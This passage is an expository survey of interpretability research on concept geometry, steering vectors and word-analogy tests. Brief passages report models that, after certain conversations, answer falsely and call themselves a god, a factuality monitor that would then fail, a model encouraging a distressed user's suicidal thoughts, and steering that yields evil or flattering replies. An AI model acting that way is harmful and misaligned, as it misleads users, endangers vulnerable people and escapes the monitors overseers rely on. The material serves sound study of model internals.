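# The geometry of concept relations inside neural networks

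## Concepts as points, directions and distances

A neural network represents the data it processes as lists of numbers. When a language model reads the word "Tuesday", it looks up a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for that word, then recomputes the list many times before it predicts what comes next. Each list is a vector, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This makes it possible to measure how far apart two words are, or to check whether the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

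Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has often looked for single directions in this space, such as one for truthfulness or one for French as opposed to English. Other work studies relational geometry, the distances, angles and arrangement among several concepts. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples. Language models represent days and months on loops and the years of history along a smooth curve, and a model of genomes represents the tree of life on a curved surface. It is still unsettled whether such relations can be measured more reliably than the direction assigned to any one concept, partly because of the data and partly because it is hard to decide what an angle between two such vectors means.

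### Activations and unembedding vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so each vector keeps the same number of entries. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one input. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists its size as 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

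In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a two-dimensional example in which a network has the vector (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs" and (0.6, 1.8) for "jump". If activations are sums of concept vectors, the activation for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). They also point out that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation. A network that tells them apart must also encode which word fills which role.

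At the end of the stack the model has to turn its final activation into a prediction. For this it holds one unembedding vector for each item in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation and the unembedding vector entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives that item a score. If λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector for the word y, then

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

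Suppose the vocabulary held only "king", with unembedding vector (1, 0), and "queen", with (1, 1), and the final activation were (2, 0.6). The score for "king" is 2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 2, and for "queen" it is 2 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of about 35% for "king" and 65% for "queen".

### Angles and principal components

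The sum of products in that calculation is the dot product. It also yields lengths and angles. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the cosine, so researchers favour it for comparing directions. For "king" and "queen" above, the dot product is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is about 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees.

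A plot cannot show 4,096 dimensions directly, so most plots of activations show principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most around their average. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the four points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first principal component therefore carries 90% of the variance, and a plot of this component alone would show the four points as two. A ring or triangle in a plot of principal components describes the points only along the plotted components, and the omitted dimensions may together hold more of the variation.

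### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea is older than the term, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found in only five papers up to the end of 2022 and in 612 by December 2025. Following a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, the survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them this way.

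A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and several exist, including the circles that language models use to represent days of the week. It is hard to see what result would count against the weak form, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of the "some".

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses in which a concept can be "represented as a direction". In the subspace sense, the differences between the vectors of paired words are all parallel, as with γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man"). In the measurement sense, a linear probe can estimate how likely the concept is from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others.

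For a model's last layer, the first two senses are connected by a short calculation. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

log P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x) = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

In the toy vocabulary, the difference vector is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0.6) is 0.6, which is about the logarithm of 65/35. If the difference vectors of all male–female pairs lie along the same line, that line serves as a probe for all of them. Adding (0, 1) to the activation raises "queen" to about 83%, but in a real model, a vector added to change one concept must also have a dot product of zero with the difference vectors of every concept that should stay fixed. The vector used to change a concept therefore generally differs from the one used to read it. Park and colleagues prove that the two coincide under a special rule for measuring angles. In practice, this amounts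 to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a similar distinction for any layer. They call the vector that a feature adds to the activation its representation vector, and the vector that reads the feature back its probe vector. Let "cat" add (1, 0) and "happy" add (1, 1). These vectors are far from orthogonal, yet the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. The probe (0, 1) does the same for "happy". To keep features from disturbing each other, the dot product of one feature's probe with another feature's representation vector must be near zero. The cosine between two representation vectors, which papers on concept geometry often report, is not enough to determine whether the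 features disturb each other. "The direction for happy" may mean either the representation vector (1, 1) or the probe (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the hypothesis is true is a well-formed question only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. Their definition has two parts. A feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and offset b, W × activation + b predicts the feature with an average error over the dataset below a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses that representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe can establish that a feature is linearly represented, but only an intervention can provide evidence on whether the model uses the representation.

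The choice of feature alone can change whether a representation appears linear. Lee and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda and others on a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell "my disc" from "your disc" with 99% accuracy at the model's fourth layer, but probes for black against white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. The second result alone would look like evidence against a linear representation. The choice of layer also matters. The proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, whereas experiments with probes and steering tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has fully explained why.

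A claim about relations among concepts requires the same four things as a claim about a single feature, except that a list of concepts replaces the feature. It also requires a rule for measuring angles and distances.

### Why angles depend on the inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar one, but there are infinitely many others. Stretching the second axis threefold turns the earlier vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 3). Their cosine falls from 0.71 to 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the angle between them grows from 45 to about 72 degrees. An inner product that multiplies the product of the second coordinates by nine gives the same cosine and angle for the original vectors.

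The model's output does not determine which version is right. If the unembedding vectors for "king" and "queen" become (1, 0) and (1, 3), shrinking the second entry of the activation to match, from (2, 0.6) to (2, 0.2), keeps the scores at 2 and 2.6 and leaves every prediction unchanged. More generally, Park and colleagues show that for any invertible matrix A, replacing γ by Aγ and λ by the inverse transpose of A times λ leaves all probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles over another. Principal components also depend on the choice of coordinates. The same threefold stretch changes the variances in the four-point example from 9 and 1 to 9 and 9, so there is no leading component.

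Some geometric facts depend less on the choice of coordinates than others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the common measures by the broadest set of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged.

| Change of coordinates | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Equal and parallel offsets between points; whether points share a line or a plane |
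| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, shift | The above, and also angles and cosines between directions, and the leading principal components |
| Rotation or reflection, shift | The above, and also absolute distances |

Stretching the space keeps any parallelogram a parallelogram, but it can change a right angle. It can also turn a circle into an ellipse, though the points stay in one plane and in the same order around the loop. Some relations among concepts therefore depend on the choice of inner product, while others hold under any choice.

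Yao and colleagues accept the reply that training produces one particular set of numbers, so the angles computed from them are facts about that model. But they argue that these angles describe a single training run, and that any broader claim requires showing that the angles come out the same from other random starting points.

### What chance produces

Even after choosing an inner product, researchers need to compare a cosine with the value expected for unrelated vectors. In many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to orthogonal. The cosine of two random unit vectors with n entries is a sum of n products, each as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. Each entry has a typical size of 1/√n, so each product has a typical size of 1/n, and the sum of n such products with random signs is typically about √n × 1/n = 1/√n. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in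 Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) applies this to Gemma-2B, a small Google model with n = 2,048. The typical cosine is about 0.02, which puts two random vectors within a degree or two of a right angle. Two orthogonal concepts in that model therefore can't be distinguished from a random pair of vectors by their angle alone.

The formula assumes vectors that spread evenly in all directions, and a network's own vectors usually do not. Luisto computed the cosines between the input vectors of different tokens and found an average of 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model. Cosines between random vectors with the same number of entries, 768, would average zero and typically differ from it by less than 0.04. The average can be even higher in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward as it reads. *Lost in State Space*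 (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics. A very high cosine, like a very low one, can therefore be uninformative about whether two concepts are related.

The baseline therefore has to resemble the vectors being tested. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between what one layer adds to an activation and what the next layer adds, in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If the baseline is vectors drawn evenly from all directions, a cosine of −0.1 lies about six standard deviations from zero. When they instead drew vectors independently from the two layers' real outputs, a typical case of the effect came to roughly three standard deviations, which is still notable but much less surprising.

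A control repeats a measurement on random vectors, shuffled labels or made-up concepts to show what would appear without the claimed structure. Park and colleagues used one for the subspace sense. They took 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, and compared each word pair's difference vector with the average for the concept's other pairs. They left each pair out of its own average so that it wouldn't be partly matched against itself. They then did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up far better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Probes need their own controls because a flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training examples even when the activation holds little of the relevant structure.

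### Word counts as a source of geometry

A structure can beat every such control and still have a mundane origin. Language models learn from text, and text has a good deal of arrangement in it already. Co-occurrence statistics record how often pairs of words appear near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would give. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

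P(i) is the probability that word i appears in a short stretch of text, and P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j both appear in it. Suppose that in a million stretches, "January" appears in 1,000, "February" in 800, and both in 80. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in an average of 0.8 stretches. The ratio of 80 to 0.8 is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. A value of zero would mean that the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value would mean that they do so less often.

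Goodfire attribute the ring of months to this kind of regularity, because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts and a model that captures those contexts efficiently ends up arranging the months in a cycle. Frequency may also determine which relations become linear. Lee and colleagues review work by Jack Merullo and others in which linear relations emerged for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unclear whether frequency causes the linear structure or only accompanies it. If it is a cause, a tidy arrangement of concepts may reflect the training text as much as how the model reasons.

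### Two tools and four checks

Steering, a method that recurs in the cases below, means changing an activation while the model runs so that its output changes in a chosen way. Researchers usually average the activations for one set of examples, such as true statements, subtract the average for a contrasting set, and add the resulting vector to later activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many dictionary vectors at once.

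A structure found with these or any other methods has to face four questions.

1. Does it beat a control? The control should share whatever could produce the pattern by accident, including the number of dimensions, the uneven spread of the model's own vectors and any rescaling that the analysis applies.

2. Does it persist across prompts, layers and models? Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven families of open models each layer partly reverses what the previous layer has just written, so a pattern in one layer's output may be fainter one step later. Evidence from one model also does not automatically carry over to the next, which will have different training data and perhaps a different design.

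3. Do the data fix it uniquely? Golechha and colleagues note that the pair "king" and "queen" fits the concept male–female, but also "words in k to words in q" and "a playing card to the one below it". A single pair cannot say which of these its difference vector stands for. The freedom to choose an inner product raises the same problem for angles.

4. Does changing it change behaviour as predicted? A pattern can be present in the activations, and a probe can read it accurately, while the rest of the network makes no use of it. For a relational claim the test is stricter than for a single direction, since the arrangement has to predict where a change will lead: moving an activation a third of the way around a ring of months should shift the model's answer by four months.

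## Steering with a single concept direction

Steering directly tests whether one direction represents a concept. If it does, adding that direction to a model's activations should make the concept more prominent in the output on nearly every prompt, without changing the rest of the output. Researchers see this result for some concepts but not others.

### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset on short-sighted choices. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, labelled B and A. One copy of the prompt ends with the answer that takes the 10 dollars, and the other ends with the answer that waits. The model processes both, and the researcher records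 its activation at the answer, at one chosen layer. Subtracting the patient activation from the short-sighted one gives a difference vector. The steering vector s is the average difference over all N pairs:

s = (1/N) × Σ [a(with the concept) − a(without it)].

The steering vector s is the average "with" activation minus the average "without" activation, as described in the previous section. To steer, the researcher replaces each activation a at that layer with a + λs, where λ sets the strength. Setting λ = 1 moves the average "without" activation exactly to the average "with" activation. A negative λ steers the model away from the concept, and a very large λ garbles the text.

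The average difference can look like a sensible concept direction even when the individual differences point in very different directions. Suppose that activations have two entries and that three pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), and every difference lies within 27 degrees of it. The differences (2, 3), (2, −3) and (−1, 0) average to (1, 0), but two of them are 56 degrees away from that average and the third points the opposite way.

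### How often steering fails

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave early systematic evidence that steering vectors can be unreliable. They found that success depended mostly on the dataset used to build the vector and much less on the model, and that for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made steering fail.

Braun followed this up with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts, measuring the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, with and without steering. On average, steering raised this difference, but it lowered it on about a third of the test prompts. That share ranged across datasets from 3% to 50%, the point at which a vector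 is as likely to hinder the behaviour as to promote it.

Braun found two measurements on the training examples that predict which datasets will produce effective steering vectors. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. The other is how far apart the activations with and without the concept lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

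The length of s also reflects how closely the differences agree in direction, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio of that length to the length of s is one over their average cosine with s. Braun reports ratios near 2 for the datasets that steer best and above 4 for those that steer worst. These correspond roughly to average cosines of 0.5 and 0.25, or angles of 60 and 76 degrees. So even in the datasets that steer best, a typical difference points well away from s.

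Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is often too simple for the target behaviour. Classifiers trained on the activations separated the two groups almost completely, even in the datasets that steer badly. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

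Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter version of the work, point out that it covers one model and only multiple-choice questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, removed the first restriction. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

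SNR = |s|² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it).

Its correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model, and was still 0.74 across models after controlling for the dataset.

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations as sums of many overlapping features, one of which was the true concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features and about zero with the overlap between features. In this simulation, bad steering vectors are bad estimates of a direction that exists. The simulation cannot show that real behaviours have such a direction, because they put one in by hand. More data of the same kind would probably not help much in the real datasets, because Braun found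 that for most of them, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Even perfect estimates of concept directions might not be enough to steer each concept independently. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that independent concepts can always have independent controls. Suppose three switches, X, Y and Z, can each flip without the others. Each can have its own axis in three dimensions, but a two-dimensional space has at most two mutually orthogonal directions. This is true under any inner product, including the causal inner product that Park and colleagues proposed for concept directions.

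The probe vectors from the previous section lead to the same conclusion. A vector that changes X alone must have a dot product of zero with the probes for Y and Z. In a plane, if those two probes are not parallel, only (0, 0) meets this condition, and it does not change X either. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they may represent even more features.

Crowding also makes differences between activations ambiguous. Suppose the concepts X, Y and Z add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to an activation. A difference of (1, 1) could then mean that X and Y both changed, or that only Z did.

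From this, Gao and colleagues derive a cylindrical picture of steering for each individual prompt. The cylinder's axis runs from the prompt's present activation to the activation of a fluent output that expresses the concept. A steering vector estimated from other prompts will point partly along this axis and partly sideways. They summarise the sideways part by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. A sideways push helps the concept appear in some sectors of the plane and delays or suppresses it in others. Researchers can use the difference vector to estimate the size of the sideways push but not its sector, because several mixtures of concepts produce the same difference.

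They tested this picture on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using another language model to judge the outputs. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept needed more strength to appear, and the text stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of prompts steered towards the same concept, and found no detectable correlation (−0.034) between how similar the prompts' difference vectors were and how similar the strengths were at which the concept appeared.

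The trade-off between strength and coherence is good evidence that the sideways part matters. The near-zero correlation is weaker support for sectors, since a noisy judge would also produce one. This correlation also doesn't contradict the predictors above, which concern the average over a dataset. Gao and colleagues expect steering to be predictable on average and irregular for individual prompts.

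### Why behaviour cannot pick out one vector

Even if a steering vector worked on every prompt, it might not be the model's own direction for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue with a short proof that we can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it is.

1. For a small push, the output scores change in proportion to it: output(a + λv) ≈ output(a) + λJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, lists how much each score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation.
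2. Suppose that the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v.
4. The same holds for v + βv₀ with any number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect while pointing in different directions.

In a toy example, an activation has two entries whose sum determines how formal the output is. Steering with (1, 0) raises formality by 1. Steering with (1, −1) has no effect because its entries sum to zero. Subtracting (1, −1) once from (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is orthogonal to (1, 0). Subtracting it twice gives (−1, 2), which is about 117 degrees from (1, 0). Steering with any of these three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, 2), raises formality by 1.

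Angles between steering vectors don't reliably show how concepts are related. If the network ignores a direction, adding a large multiple of it to the vectors for two concepts brings their cosine close to 1, and adding large opposite multiples brings it close to −1, without changing either vector's effect. Difference-in-means returns one particular vector, but the training examples determine which one, and its success at steering does not show that it was the right choice.

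How far this applies to a real model depends on how many directions the later layers ignore, and J varies from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the later layers ignore a great many, because activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can span at most 200 dimensions. Pushing along a direction in which activations seldom vary may also have a strong effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown these to be the directions the later layers ignore.

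Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector of length one at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the trait in the outputs for 100 test prompts. They compared the scores with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the scores of their outputs differed by a d of only 0.19.

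These results are less decisive than they look, partly because two vectors that both did very little would also give a small d. In a further test on ordinary prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. A bigger problem is that the later layers clearly responded to the orthogonal vectors. Adding one as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's raw next-word scores by 41 to 118 units, compared with 44 to 113 for the steering vector itself.

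Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further, and that the orthogonal addition moved Qwen's scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. Geometry alone predicts about the same ratio. Replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length shifts the activation by √2 lengths, while adding the orthogonal vector shifts it by one length, so a network that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71.

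Braun provides better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behaviour, using vectors made for each behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no style clearly steered better than the others on average, and behaviours that steered well with one style tended to steer well with the rest. Agreement between styles was much less consistent on individual prompts, and negative for some pairs, so the vectors were not interchangeable.

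Venkatesh and Kurapath write that "the limitation is representational, not functional." Steering still changes outputs in the intended direction, but the fact that a vector makes text more formal does not show that the vector is how the model represents formality.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction's meaning can also change while the model is in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". They then fitted a linear classifier to the activations at the answer, so that factual answers scored high and false ones low. The margin is the factual answer's score minus the false answer's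 score, summed over all questions. It is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do.

After a user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of inverted answers, the margin along the factuality direction became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues then refitted the classifier with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to sort facts correctly in both settings. They did this to rule out the possibility that the classifier had only learned which answer the context called for.

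They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, about chakras, the model ends up describing itself as a god. The refitted direction still sorted general science questions correctly afterwards, but it sorted questions on the topic of the conversation backwards. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar pattern:

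| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | n/a |
| Chakras | 77.8% | n/a | n/a | 0% |

The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had little effect, even one about a language model that gains consciousness. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any change.

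In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model along a direction taken from just before the answer. In an empty context, this pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same vector pushed it towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it worked as intended, so success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. They tested only a few conversations and do not know the mechanism. Still, a monitor that relied on this direction to catch falsehoods would have failed on the topics where the model had started to answer wrongly.

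The relations among statements also changed, since answers on the topic swapped sides while general facts stayed where they were. In separate work, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ with the persona a prompt gives the model, and that this affects both steering and probes.

### Where single directions do work

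Single directions have had some success. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents directions for monitoring and controlling character traits. A companion post of the same name gives examples in which adding the vectors produced evil, flattering or made-up responses, and also describes experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the method to 53 traits in open models.

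Researchers can also predict where steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) takes an activation from the middle of a model and multiplies it by the unembedding vectors, as if it were the final activation. A concept's accessibility at that layer is the share of prompts for which the correct word scores highest. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Accessibility was 0.70 for the continent a place belongs to, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to parity (whether a number is odd or even) scored below 0.05, and steering barely affected them.

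Billa distinguishes three situations. If even a nonlinear probe cannot find the concept at a layer, no steering method can work there. If only a nonlinear probe can find it, the layer contains the information, but steering with a difference-in-means vector fails. If the concept can already be read with the unembedding vectors, simple steering works. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe recovered geographical facts perfectly at its best layer, while the unembedding vectors recovered only 28% at their best layer. At layer 15, near the middle of the model, the unembedding vectors recovered nothing for any of five tasks, and steering had no effect.

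The prediction is fairly narrow, because every answer was a single word or symbol, and both the measurement and the steering test concern how strongly the model favours that answer. The 24 families were also closely matched, with two possible answers each. Among tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant. Within those limits, accessibility in Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering in the Llama model, with a correlation of 0.88.

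In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered open-ended text along a single direction. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. For each model, they subtracted the average over all roles from the average for its ordinary behaviour to get a vector they call the Assistant Axis. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity, and sometimes made their text mystical and theatrical.

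The axis can also be used to monitor a model. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama's activations drifted away from the assistant end of the axis until the model encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues made harmful and bizarre responses less frequent, without reducing the models' capabilities, by keeping activations within their normal range along the axis.

They found this direction by examining how the role vectors were arranged. The first principal component of these vectors ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' ordinary behaviour lay near one end of it. The Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with this component at the middle layer of every model. The roles' positions along the component were also similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. For the third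 component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's component was almost uncorrelated with either.

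## Word analogies: king, man, woman, queen

The best-known arrangement of concepts in a network is a parallelogram. If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", the four word vectors form its corners, and king − man + woman = queen. Unlike an angle, this relation doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. But real word vectors satisfy the equation only approximately, and judging whether they are close enough still requires a measure of closeness.

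### The analogy test

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found the pattern in a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The model stored one input vector per word, and pairs of words with the same relation had similar offsets. For example, the offset from "apple" to "apples" was close to the offset from "car" to "cars". The model was trained only to predict the next word, so nobody had designed it to arrange words this way.

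They built a test from questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and answered each one in three steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length one.
2. Compute y = b − a + c.
3. Answer with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with y.

The best vectors gave the right answer to 39.6% of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". A random guess from the 82,000-word vocabulary would almost never be right.

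*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two simpler networks, now known as word2vec, and a larger test. The test has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, covering 14 relations from capital cities to plural verbs. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong. One of the networks, skip-gram, learns to predict the words that surround each word. Using 640 numbers to represent each word, it answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar correctly.

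### Why the test excludes the input words

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they exclude the question's three words from the search, and the test depends heavily on this exclusion. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed every word as an answer. The nearest word was then the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the comparison with vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when the question's words were allowed.

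The reason is simple geometry. Subtracting "king" from king − man + woman leaves woman − man, so the landing point is always exactly one gender step away from "king". "Queen" can win only if it lies closer than that. Let r be the step from "man" to "woman" and r′ the step from "king" to "queen". The landing point is |r − r′| away from "queen", which is less than |r| only if

cos(r, r′) > |r′| / (2|r|).

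If the two steps are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other. The same condition applies to the official scoring, because among vectors of length one, the word with the highest cosine is also the nearest. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also finds that the failure occurs because the offsets of different pairs are not similar enough, not because the offsets are short.

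Excluding the input words allows a correct answer even when the two steps barely agree, though the exclusion is reasonable in itself, since a person wouldn't answer "king" either. Linzen measured how much of the success doesn't depend on the offset. Choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70% of the plural questions, because a plural usually lies close to its singular. Moving in the opposite direction from the offset still solved 45% of them. Averaged over all relations, the standard method scored 60% and choosing the nearest neighbour scored 24%, so the offset does contribute.

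Linzen also reversed the questions. "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?" uses the same four points as "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?", so a test of parallelograms should give similar results in both directions. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and states, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals.

The exclusion has also distorted claims about social bias. Researchers often cite "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that word vectors contain stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues point out that the standard code cannot return "doctor", because "doctor" is in the question. With Google News vectors, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gives "homemaker" with the exclusion and "computer programmer" without it. They stress that word vectors do contain biases, and that other methods detect them better.

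### Which relations pass

High scores on the original word2vec analogy test also depend on which relations it contains. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. The paper reports results on both tests for the same set of word vectors, produced by GloVe, a method that fits vectors directly to co-occurrence counts. They scored 80.4% on the word2vec test and 28.5% on BATS.

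Capitals and their countries make up more than half of the questions about meaning in the word2vec test, and they happen to be among the easiest. BATS gives every relation 50 word pairs. Gladkova and colleagues published detailed results for a second set of vectors, which they computed from word counts and which found the same relations easy or hard as GloVe did:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
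|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
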